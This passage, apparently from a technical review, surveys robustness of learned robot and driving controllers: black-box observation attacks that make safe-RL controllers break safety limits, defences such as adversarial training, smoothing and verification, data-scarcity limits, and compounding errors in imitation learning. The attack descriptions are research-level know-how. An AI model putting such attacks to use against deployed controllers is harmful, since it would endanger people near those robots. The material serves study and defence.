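Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's action probabilities, C is the largest violation score in one step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. They conclude from the term p that a controller should keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the formula gives it little support, because with γ = 0.99 the other term in the bracket is 99 and p is at most 1. Keeping a distance therefore lowers the limit by at most 1%.

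### Five simulations and a physical robot

The attacks in these studies mostly used the controller's own parameters or its internal estimates of reward and harm. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that uses neither. The attacker builds a substitute for the controller from recordings of 20 safe episodes and practice in a matching simulator, then searches for perturbations that work on the substitute and applies them to the real controller.

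The table shows the number of time steps in which the controller broke a safety limit, averaged over episodes, at the largest perturbation size in the main comparison. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in the road-driving task, where the only violation was exceeding 10 km/h.

| Task | No perturbation | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car, circle | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Car, run | 0.10 | 256.62 |
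| Drone, circle | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| Drone, run | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| Road driving | 0.01 | 11.93 |

Counting violations per episode can understate the harm. With larger perturbations, the circling drone broke its limit in a greater share of steps, but its total violations per episode fell because 94% of its episodes ended early.

Random noise was also harmful in these simulations, raising the running drone's violations from 0 to about 129 steps and the circling car's from 0.7 to 39 in a separate comparison at ε = 0.10. The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and perturbation size.

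In the physical test, by contrast, the attack with ε = 0.1 drove a small wheeled robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot drove using 128 numbers that summarized its camera image, together with its speed and turning rate. It never left the track in 20 runs without perturbations or in 5 runs with random noise. With only five runs, the true exit rate under random noise could be as high as 45%, but that is still well below the rate under attack.

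Fan and colleagues altered the 130 numbers inside the software and left the camera image unchanged. Their result therefore shows what an intruder in the robot's perception software could do, but not that someone could achieve the same effect by placing an object beside the track.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on worst-case perturbations. For behaviour cloning, the training objective becomes

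minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(π_θ(x_i + δ), a_i)

Before each update, a search looks for the input change that maximizes the current controller's error, and training then reduces that error. A ten-step search makes each update take roughly eleven times as much computation. In reinforcement learning, the controller is instead trained on altered observations.

Training a controller on perturbed inputs can prevent it from learning the task at all. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed half of the hopper's training steps, its reward without any perturbation fell from 3,168 to 174. Liu and colleagues had more success by increasing the perturbations gradually and searching for ones that caused violations or steered the controller toward high rewards. In the car task, their training reduced the violation score under attack from 184 to about 0.02. It also lowered reward in normal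 operation. With the version that searched for violations, reward fell by 10% in that task and by 56% for the circling drone.

Training on random noise gave the car no protection, as the linear argument would suggest. Its score under attack was still 184.

Progress in making image classifiers robust to small input changes has been substantial but incomplete. CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf* listed a top robust accuracy of 71.07% in April 2026. Robust accuracy here is the share of small photographs, in ten classes, that a network still classifies correctly after a set of standard attacks has altered each pixel by up to 8/255. The top network dates from 2023, and the best one listed from 2021 scored 66.11%. Newer networks may do better, since the list has only three entries. The true worst-case accuracy could also be lower, because the networks were tested only against particular attacks.

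### Smoothness penalties

A smoothness penalty discourages abrupt changes of action by adding a term to the training objective, without altering the training observations. For a controller with continuous outputs, Zhang and colleagues penalise the largest difference between its action at s and its action at any permitted observation ŝ. For a controller that picks from a list of actions, they penalise cases in which a permitted observation could make another action score higher than the chosen one.

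On the humanoid, the penalty raised the reward under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074 and the reward without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. On the hopper, it raised the reward under attack only from 734 to 1,403. A penalty can also discourage correct changes of action, such as the braking controller's switch at 35 m.

Studies disagree about whether smoothness penalties or adversarial training better reduces safety violations. Liu and colleagues found that smoothness penalties often failed and adversarial training worked better. Fan and colleagues found the reverse when they attacked controllers that Liu and colleagues had released. On the circling car, one version of the penalty cut violations under attack from 96.8 steps to 0.8, while the two main forms of adversarial training cut them only to about 66. On the running drone, both forms of adversarial training increased violations,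 while the penalty reduced normal reward from 1,137 to 553.

The disagreement may come partly from the size of the perturbations. Liu and colleagues trained their cars for a limit of 0.05 and their drones for 0.025, whereas Fan and colleagues compared the defences at 0.10. The strength of the attacks also matters. Liu and colleagues reported a violation score of 91 on the circling car for what appears to be the same penalty, even though their perturbations were half as large. Their attack used the controller's own estimates of future violations, which Fan and colleagues' attack could not access. The figure of 0.8 may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence.

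### Averaging over noise

Another defence runs the controller many times on noisy copies of the same observation and takes the most common action. If an attacker shifts the observation slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The most common action can therefore change only if its share of the votes was already close to that of another action. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in each input, an action that wins with probability p is certain to remain the winner within a straight-line distance of

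σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. The controller can be any function at all, because the proof relies only on the noise.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network outputs "brake" for all 1,000 noisy copies. By the rule of three, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, so the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.75 ≈ 0.69. If a million copies agreed, the distance would be about 1.13, which is less than double for a thousand times as much computation. A change of 0.69 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels is only 0.0069 per pixel. With 1,000 copies per decision, a controller that makes ten decisions a second would need 10,000 network evaluations a second. Increasing the noise extends the guarantee but hides detail that the controller may need.

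For a quantity such as the distance to an obstacle, the median of the noisy estimates can replace the vote. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses this method as one step in a proof of safety. Earlier guarantees for averaged controllers were either that the action stays the same or that the reward stays above a minimum, and neither ensures that a car avoids a collision.

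### Computed output bounds

Verification tools calculate limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs. The simplest method passes a range through each layer. If an input x lies between 1 and 2, and two units both return x, each unit's output also lies between 1 and 2. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the method puts the result between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. These overestimates grow with each layer until the limits are too wide to prove anything.

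Better tools express each limit as a linear function of the inputs, so in this example the two copies of x cancel. If the limits are still too wide, the tools split the region or the possible states of the ReLU units into smaller cases. Developers can also train a network to keep its computed limits narrow, which makes proofs easier but may reduce the network's accuracy.

An annual competition compares these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven of them, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. Some test problems existed only to catch faulty tools, including a set of false statements with counterexamples that are hard to find. The networks varied greatly in size:

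| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone controller (stability) | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu networks | 13,000 each | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 |

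The table gives the sizes of the networks entered, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. Tools can probably prove some properties of networks with a few million parameters. The team that entered the 100-class image classifiers first removed the images that a basic version of its method could already verify. For VGGNet16, the problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, so a proof about that network could cover only changes to a single pixel.

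How hard a network is to verify depends on its parameter count, the number of varying inputs, the size of the perturbation, and how the network was built and trained, so no single parameter count separates networks that tools can verify from those they can't. The two vision transformers had few layers to make them easier to verify, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In the language category, the networks had about 4,000 parameters and sorted sentences, some concerning medical advice, that a separate language model had already converted into numbers. A proof about one of these networks does not cover the language model.

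The organisers of VNN-COMP, a verification competition, want to extend verification to robots and cite vision-language-action models as a reason. These models control robots from images and instructions, and often have billions of parameters.

Because a change of action can be harmless, Wu and colleagues try to prove safety directly. They calculate which states the perception network might output under any perturbation up to ε and which actions the policy might take in those states, then simulate each of those actions. If no branch reaches an unsafe state within the chosen time, they have proved the controller safe for that starting point and that ε. The number of branches can grow quickly, since two possible actions at every step give 1,024 branches after ten steps and about a billion after 30. The method also requires an accurate simulator.

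### Are worst-case perturbations realistic?

Engineers can reasonably object that natural disturbances are not chosen to cause the worst case. Random noise has essentially no chance of flipping the decision in the 10,000-pixel example, and it did not push the physical robot off its track. An attacker who can alter 130 numbers inside a robot's software might also be able to change its steering commands directly. Wu and colleagues accept that such attacks are very rare, but argue that safety matters most when they happen.

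But natural changes are not independent noise. Suppose fog brightens all 10,000 pixels by the same amount, and 55% of the weights are positive. A brightening of 0.01 moves the score by

(5,500 − 4,500) × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1

which is ten times the typical effect of random noise and a tenth of the worst case. Fog can easily brighten an image by 0.1, and then the score moves by 1.0, as far as in the worst case at 0.01. So natural changes may be poorly aligned with a network's weights and still do as much harm, simply because they are larger.

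The medical results support this concern, since putting patients' messages in lower case changed some of the advice. Random noise in Fan and colleagues' simulations also caused many violations, without any search for harmful noise. These examples show that some controllers fail under changes nobody designed to harm them, but not that a defence against worst-case perturbations would have helped. A guarantee for changes of 0.01 does not cover fog that changes every pixel by 0.1, and a guarantee for every possible change of 0.1 would include vast numbers of images that no weather could produce.

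One compromise is to search for the worst case only among natural changes. The aircraft taxiing controller in the table has an image generator attached to its input. Two of the generator's four inputs set the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two vary the surroundings. A tool can then examine every combination of those four numbers instead of every possible pixel change. The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, and a real taxiway may look different from all of them.

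## Why scarce data makes responses to small changes less reliable

Scarce data makes a controller's responses to small input changes less reliable because there are too few examples to determine where the decision boundary should go. A controller can also be fragile for a separate reason, even with plentiful data, if its most predictive features are fragile.

### Two boundaries that fit the same recordings

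Suppose the recordings at 20 m/s include "continue" at 38 m and beyond, and "brake" at 20 m and below, from a few occasions when an animal ran onto the road and off again, but nothing in between. One controller starts braking at 36 m and another at 26 m. Both reproduce every recorded action, so counting errors on the recordings cannot distinguish them. With an obstacle 30 m ahead, the first controller brakes immediately. The second continues for half a second, brakes with 20 m left, and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

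Training tends to produce certain boundaries, whether or not they are safe. Simple linear models approach the boundary halfway between the nearest examples on either side. Here that is 29 m, so a car 30 m from the obstacle would continue and crash. One extra recording of braking at 34 m would move the halfway point to 36 m, which is just enough, while adding only recordings beyond 38 m, even a million of them, would leave it at 29 m.

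With more inputs, the recordings leave more undecided. Take a score that is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with weights w, and ten recorded emergencies x_1 to x_10. There are at least 9,990 independent directions v for which v·x_i = 0 in all ten emergencies. Adding such a v to the weights changes none of the ten scores:

(w + v)·x_i = w·x_i

But it changes the response to a perturbation δ by v·δ, which can be large. Training on only these ten examples would never correct v, because each gradient step moves the weights only along the recorded inputs. In the other directions, the weights would keep their random starting values unless a penalty on large weights shrank them. Ordinary recordings also constrain a linear model, since it uses the same weights everywhere. They may constrain a deep network less, because different units can be active in emergencies.

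### The sample cost of robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out how many examples a learner needs in a simple model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d inputs:

x = y·θ + σ·z

Here θ is an unknown pattern whose entries have a typical size of 1, and z is independent, normally distributed noise. The noise level σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), where d is the number of inputs, so each input may become less reliable as d grows.

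For ordinary accuracy, one example is enough. A learner that uses y·x from that example as its weights misclassifies at most 1% of new examples, with high probability. Robust error is stricter and counts an example as wrong if any change of up to ε per input would make it wrong. For a small constant ε, the number of examples n is

sufficient if n ≥ c₁ · ε² · √d

insufficient if n ≤ c₂ · ε² · √d / log d

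where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The second line holds at the highest noise level and for every learning method. Below that limit, the expected robust error is almost 50%, and a classifier that always gives the same answer does about as well. Quadrupling the number of inputs roughly doubles the number of examples required.

With 10,000 inputs, entries of θ equal to +1 or −1, and σ = 5, about 42% of the learned weights have the wrong sign after one training example. The classifier still makes fewer than one error in 10,000 on unperturbed inputs, because it adds up so many inputs that the mistakes in its weights mostly cancel. A worst-case perturbation acts through all the weights at once, including the wrong ones, so a change of 0.25 per input flips about half of the answers. Averaging three examples brings the error under this perturbation below 1%. Robustness requires only two extra examples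 here because the task is so easy. The theorem describes how this requirement grows with the number of inputs, but it does not predict how many examples of emergencies a driving controller needs.

The proof of the lower limit starts from the best estimate of θ that any learner can make from n examples, a vector m. As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples are centred on m and new negative ones on −m. If no entry of m is larger than ε in magnitude, an adversary can subtract m from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones, and the learner can no longer tell the two classes apart. With more examples, the entries of m grow until they are too large for the adversary to cancel. The same limit applies without an adversary if the typical appearance of each class shifts by this amount between training and use.

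In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all its training images, even under attack. On new images, it correctly classified 87% without an attack and 47% with one. On a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, accuracy without an attack levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

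Schmidt and colleagues also describe a case in which robustness requires no extra examples. If every input is either +1 or −1, rounding to the nearer value removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Rounding helped on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but not on CIFAR-10. Real images may also be less noisy than the model assumes, and a learner with built-in knowledge of the task could need fewer examples. For instance, a braking controller that already includes the stopping rule has little left to learn about where to switch.

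Some of the missing data may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part, which requires labels, and a stability part, which doesn't because it measures only whether predictions change under perturbation. With enough unlabelled data, robust learning can then be almost as easy as ordinary learning. This would help a developer with thousands of hours of unlabelled driving, but emergencies are rare in those recordings too.

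More data also doesn't always help robust models catch up with ordinary ones on unperturbed inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in some simple models, more data widens the gap before eventually narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can lower a robust model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

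### Robust accuracy on rare classes

The earlier results concern the total amount of data. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead studied what happens when some classes have much less data than others. They removed images from CIFAR-10 until the most common class had 10 to 100 times as many as the rarest, then applied adversarial training. Accuracy under attack was lower for rarer classes. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and the drop was largest for the rare classes.

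The table gives average accuracy over all classes. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correct answers that the attacks made incorrect.

| Imbalance | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 1 | 79.5% | 35.5% | 55% |
| 20 to 1 | 74.1% | 32.0% | 57% |
| 50 to 1 | 62.3% | 28.2% | 55% |
| 100 to 1 | 56.7% | 26.0% | 54% |

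Greater imbalance lowered both kinds of accuracy, but the share of correct answers overturned by small input changes stayed about the same. On average, the networks therefore lost robust accuracy because they got more images wrong to begin with. The averages could hide a difference between classes, since a network trained on very imbalanced data gets a larger share of its correct answers from common classes.

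Wu and colleagues found that common classes were more robust when the network was trained on an imbalanced data set than on a balanced one of the same total size. They attribute this to the network's bias towards predicting those classes, which makes it harder for a perturbation to move an image out of a common class and easier to move one out of a rare class. In a driving controller, the common action is "continue", so the same bias would make it easier for a small input change to overturn a decision to brake.

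Correcting the bias raised ordinary accuracy much more than accuracy under attack. At a class imbalance of 50 to 1, one adjustment for class size increased ordinary accuracy from 62.3% to 74.5%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 28.2% to 30.6%. Some other adjustments appeared to improve robustness by up to ten points against a single gradient-based attack, but showed almost no improvement against a stronger set of attacks. They had changed the scale of the scores, which made the gradient search less effective but did not make the decisions safer.

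*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) found that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, considerably improved robustness on imbalanced data, although earlier work on balanced data had not found this. Combined with an adjustment for class size, augmentation improved robustness on imbalanced CIFAR-10 by 6.66% over the best method from 2021. Augmentation adds no new scenes, so part of the problem must have been how the networks used the images they had.

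*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports larger gains on the rare classes themselves. Self-distillation trains a network partly on the outputs of a network of the same kind. It raised accuracy under attack on rare classes by 20.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 7.1 on a 100-class version, and 3.8 on Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. These figures are for the type of gradient-based attack that gave misleading results in 2021, so the gains against stronger attacks could be smaller.

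### Collision-free data with little variety

An area can also have many recordings but lack the ones that matter. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies learned dynamics models, which predict what a robot will observe after a given action. A planner can use such a model to reject dangerous actions before the robot takes them.

The main example is a simulated car that moves at 1 m/s and steers around a disc with a radius of 0.4 m. The model learned only from drives without collisions. The recordings were densest near the disc, but the steering there varied little because most other steering would have caused a crash. The model therefore had little evidence of how steering affects the outcome close to the disc, and its predictions there responded too weakly to steering, even though a given change in steering turns the simulated car by the same angle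 wherever it is.

This weak response can defeat a detector that rejects unfamiliar outcomes. If the model predicts nearly the same result for a dangerous turn as for a recorded safe one, the predicted result looks familiar and the detector accepts it. Yu and colleagues prove when this must happen. Let d be the distance between the proposed action and a recorded one. Suppose that the true outcome changes by at least M·d, the predicted outcome changes by at most L·d, and L is smaller than M. Then

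prediction error ≥ (M − L)·d − e₀

where e₀ is the error for the recorded action. If the detector's score rises by at most K per unit of change in the prediction, and the recorded action scored γ below the rejection threshold, the detector accepts every action with

d ≤ γ/(K·L)

For example, if M = 1, L = 0.2, K = 1, e₀ = 0.05 and γ = 0.3, the detector accepts actions up to 1.5 units from the recorded one, although the prediction is already wrong by at least 0.75 at one unit. If the model is less responsive, its errors grow faster and the detector accepts actions even farther from the recorded one.

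To address this, they penalize the model during training when its predictions respond too little to the action, but only where those predictions lie close to many others from the training data. They tested this by letting a controller propose random actions and replacing those the detector rejected. The table shows the share of runs without a collision for the simulated car and a four-legged robot trained on 60 minutes of collision-free driving by a person.

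| How the detector judges unfamiliarity | Car, standard model | Car, with penalty | Robot, standard model | Robot, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to training outcomes | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Generative model of outcomes | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Disagreement among ten networks | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

The penalty helped in every case, but the robot results are uncertain because each comes from only 50 trials, and even 50 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. The 15% and 75% are not whole numbers of successes out of 50, so those trials may have been counted differently. In a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack, the penalty reduced failures from 11.8% to 4.7% but increased unfinished attempts from 1.3% to 5.3%. Requiring a stronger response raised failures to 12.8%, slightly worse than with no penalty.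 The penalty makes predictions respond to actions, but it can't teach the correct response, because the data still contain no crashes.

A dynamics model should change its prediction when the action changes. Smoothness penalties on controllers are compatible with this because they apply to a different input, the observation. They make the controller less sensitive to small observation errors, which should not change its action.

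### Safe actions that change faster with the task

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour can also be harder to learn because it changes more sharply from one task to another. A rule that changes sharply needs closely spaced examples. If a rule has Lipschitz constant L and two examples are a distance h apart, its value halfway between them can differ from its value at either example by up to L·h/2. If L doubles, the spacing must halve to keep the same accuracy, which takes about eight times as many examples when tasks differ in three dimensions.

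They analyse a linear system in which the next state is

x_(t+1) = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t

where u is the action and w is a disturbance. The task is a matrix Q that sets how heavily to penalise each departure from zero, and a fixed matrix R penalises large actions. For each Q, control theory gives a best controller u = K·x that ignores worst-case disturbances, which the paper calls unsafe, and another that performs best under the worst disturbances of limited total size, which it calls safe. The question is how fast K changes as Q changes. Under certain conditions on the matrices,

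L_safe ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] · L_unsafe

Here ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and α, which is at most 1, measures how well the extremes of A, B and R align.

With α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal to 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe controller changes at least 3.3 times as fast as the unsafe one. If ‖A‖ is 0.25, the factor is 0.67, so the theorem does not show that the safe controller changes faster. The factor becomes arbitrarily large only as ‖A‖ approaches zero, when the system returns to zero almost by itself and the unsafe controller hardly needs to change between tasks. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about difficult systems than the phrase "arbitrarily large" suggests. In simulations, however, the safe controller consistently changed faster, including where the theorem's conditions failed.

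Slutzky and colleagues then trained networks to imitate safe and unsafe teachers. In the quadcopter simulation, each task was a target position. One safe teacher avoided a set of forbidden cubes and another coped with worst-case pushes, while the unsafe teacher ignored both. The table shows how far each network's actions were from its teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
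| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids cubes) | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (resists pushes) | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |

On new quadcopter tasks, the networks that learned from safe teachers had six to eight times the error of the one that learned from the unsafe teacher. With the cubes, this is probably because safe routes to two targets a few centimetres apart can pass on opposite sides of a cube, while the unsafe teacher flies almost the same straight line to both. The difference was smaller for a language model trained to do office tasks in a simulated browser, which had an error on new tasks of 25.9 with the safe teacher and 16.9 with the unsafe one.

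These errors measure how far the controller's actions are from the teacher's, not whether it collides, and a large difference can be harmless in open space. The study also covers only imitation, so a controller that practised in the simulator might do better. But the results suggest that good performance on new tasks is poor evidence of safe performance on them. They also show why scarce data is especially harmful near a hazard, where the right action changes fastest and recordings of the alternatives are rarest.

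### Fragility where data is plentiful

Scarcity cannot be the only cause of fragility, because networks also fail on classes with plenty of examples. In experiments by Wu and colleagues with a class imbalance of 50 to 1, a network without adversarial training classified 77.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% under a gradient-based attack, even in the most common class.

Classes also differ in robustness for reasons unrelated to their size. When all ten classes of CIFAR-10 had the same number of images, adversarially trained networks were still much less robust on birds, cats and deer. Their internal representations of cats overlapped with those of other animals, so a small change could move an image across a class boundary. *TAET* (2025) describes an earlier defence that did badly on the three rarest classes and also on cats, although the data set had more cats than six of the other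 classes. Similarly, the early ACAS Xu controllers learned from a huge table of computed advice and still steered aircraft into collisions.

Scarcity explains why a boundary can be misplaced where there are no recordings, why robustness on the training images may not carry over to new ones, and why rare classes do worse than common ones after adversarial training. The use of predictive but fragile features, rather than scarcity, explains the 0% on common classes, because ordinary training rewards those features no matter how many examples it uses. Fragile features do not explain why a braking controller with two reliable inputs switches at 29 m.

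These two problems need different remedies. Adding a recording of braking at 34 m to the training data corrects a braking boundary misplaced at 29 m, but making the controller rely less on a fragile feature requires changing the training objective or the inputs. A controller can have both problems in the same emergency, so adversarial training on ten emergencies may make it robust around those ten but leave it unreliable in an eleventh.

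## How one wrong action leads to the next

In closed loop, a wrong action changes what the controller observes next, and the recordings may hardly cover the new situation. Suppose a careful driver stays within 20 cm of the lane's centre in nearly all the recordings. A controller trained on them steers slightly too far left and ends up 40 cm off centre. It has few examples of steering back from there, so it is more likely to choose badly again. The next error may take it to 80 cm, where it has no examples.

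A test on the driver's recordings would not reveal this problem. The controller could match the driver in 99.9% of recorded moments and still leave the lane, because the driver was never 80 cm off centre.

### How far errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let ε be the rate at which the controller departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

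controller's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²·ε

The controller's chance of making a mistake while still on the expert's path is at most T·ε. After the first mistake it may never return to that path, but the total cost of the run cannot exceed T. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²·ε.

With an error rate ε of 0.001 over T = 500 steps (50 seconds at ten decisions a second), the extra cost can be as high as 250. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the extra cost would be T·ε = 0.5.

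The worst case can happen. In a 500-step run, a controller might be wrong half the time at the first step and never wrong again as long as it stays on the expert's path. Its average error rate on that path is 0.5/500 = 0.001. If a wrong first step makes every later step wrong too, half of its runs contain 500 bad steps, and the average is 250 bad steps per run.

Errors that are spread evenly do less damage, but they still compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. With an error rate of 0.001, the formula they give yields about 92 expected mistakes in 500 steps, compared with 0.5 if errors did not affect later predictions.

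Doubling the length of a run quadruples the bound. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1,000, the highest cost a run of that length can have, so it is uninformative for longer runs.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which collects the missing examples by letting the controller make its mistakes during training:

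1. Train a controller on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the controller drive, and record the states it reaches. The expert can take over for some of the steps, which helps in early rounds when the controller is still poor.
3. Ask the expert which action he or she would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train again.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the version that does best on separate validation data.

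In the lane example, the second round would include positions 40 cm off centre, each labelled with the steering that brings the car back.

The improved bound depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, DAgger produces a policy with

expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + u·T·ε_N + a constant

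Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the states visited over all N rounds. If the expert can always recover within about three steps, u is about 3. With ε_N = 0.001 and T = 500, the main term is then 1.5 instead of 250.

ε_N and ε are different quantities, though, and ε_N could easily be higher because DAgger's policy has to fit the expert's answers in many awkward states as well as the ordinary ones. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is not true for deep networks, and that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to u·T.

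The more serious limitation for safety is that u can be as large as T, in which case DAgger's bound is no better than that of behaviour cloning. Many safety-critical events are of this kind. In the braking example, a car that continues when the obstacle is 34 m away will crash even if a perfect driver takes over half a second later. DAgger can make that mistake less frequent by supplying examples of braking at 34 m, but the car will still crash whenever it makes the mistake.

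The data is also hard to collect because the controller has to reach bad states, which is unsafe on a public road, and a human expert has to judge the right steering angle without feeling the car respond. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless, and found that it outperformed earlier methods.

### Continuous actions

In the T²·ε bound, an action is wrong if it differs from the expert's at all. This definition works for a choice between "brake" and "continue", but not for a steering angle, because a learned controller will almost never output exactly the expert's 3.172°. Its error rate is therefore close to 100%, which makes the bound useless.

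In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied controllers that closely but imperfectly imitate an expert. The systems they considered seem easy to control because the expert's rule is smooth and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. Yet they proved that for some of these systems, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use exceeds the error achievable on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Adding the same random noise to the imitator's action in every state does not help.

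Exponential growth is much worse than quadratic growth. If an error of 1 mm grows by 5% at each step, it reaches about 13 cm after 100 steps and 17 m after 200. Under quadratic growth, doubling the number of steps would only quadruple the error.

A controller can make deviations grow in a system that would settle down if left alone. Suppose a deviation x halves at every step without any control. A controller that subtracts 0.7x leaves −0.2x, so the deviation shrinks faster. One that adds 0.7x by mistake leaves 1.2x, so the deviation grows by 20% per step. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two systems with different experts, where each expert's rule would destabilise the other system. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system the controller is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates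 well on the recordings makes at least one of the systems unstable.

In simulations of a system built to be difficult, errors compounded severely under ordinary behaviour cloning. Taking random actions, or none at all, caused larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy.

The theory points to several ways out:

- **More varied recordings.** If the expert's data are sufficiently spread out around the usual path, and the expert keeps the system stable, plain behaviour cloning has only limited compounding. A very consistent expert can therefore be a poor teacher.
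- **Action chunking.** The controller predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again, which gives its errors fewer chances to feed back into its decisions. In the simulations, chunks of four or eight actions improved the results.
- **Diffusion policies.** These generate an action by gradually refining random noise, so their randomness can differ from state to state. They also compounded less than ordinary behaviour cloning.

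Chunking also delays a car's reactions in traffic. At ten decisions a second, a car that commits to eight actions does not react to anything new for 0.8 seconds. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable by itself, recordings alone are not enough in the worst case, whatever the algorithm or type of policy. The results concern the hardest systems of each type, so they do not predict how quickly errors grow in a particular car or robot, but they show that a stable system and a low error on recordings are not always enough.

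### Robot arms in slightly changed scenes

Tests of robot arms give some idea of how well today's policies perform once they leave the recorded path. The policies tested are vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction. Many of the tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket.

High scores on the original LIBERO tasks are weak evidence of robustness. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that the original test tasks differ from the training tasks only by barely visible changes in where the objects start. A policy that has memorised the movements can therefore do very well.

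In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models while changing seven aspects of the tasks one at a time. The table shows the success rates of three models and the average drop across all ten.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Average drop, ten models (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 62 |
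| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 60 |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 | 40 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 25 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 23 |

Fei and colleagues summarise the worst of these results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Those figures are for particular models and changes, and the table shows how much the results depend on both.

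Changing the arm's starting pose is the most relevant test for compounding errors because it puts the arm where a few bad actions might have taken it, with the scene and the task unchanged. π0's success rate fell from 94% to under 7%, so it had apparently learned very little about getting back on course. The test does not measure how often the policies' own errors move the arm that far.

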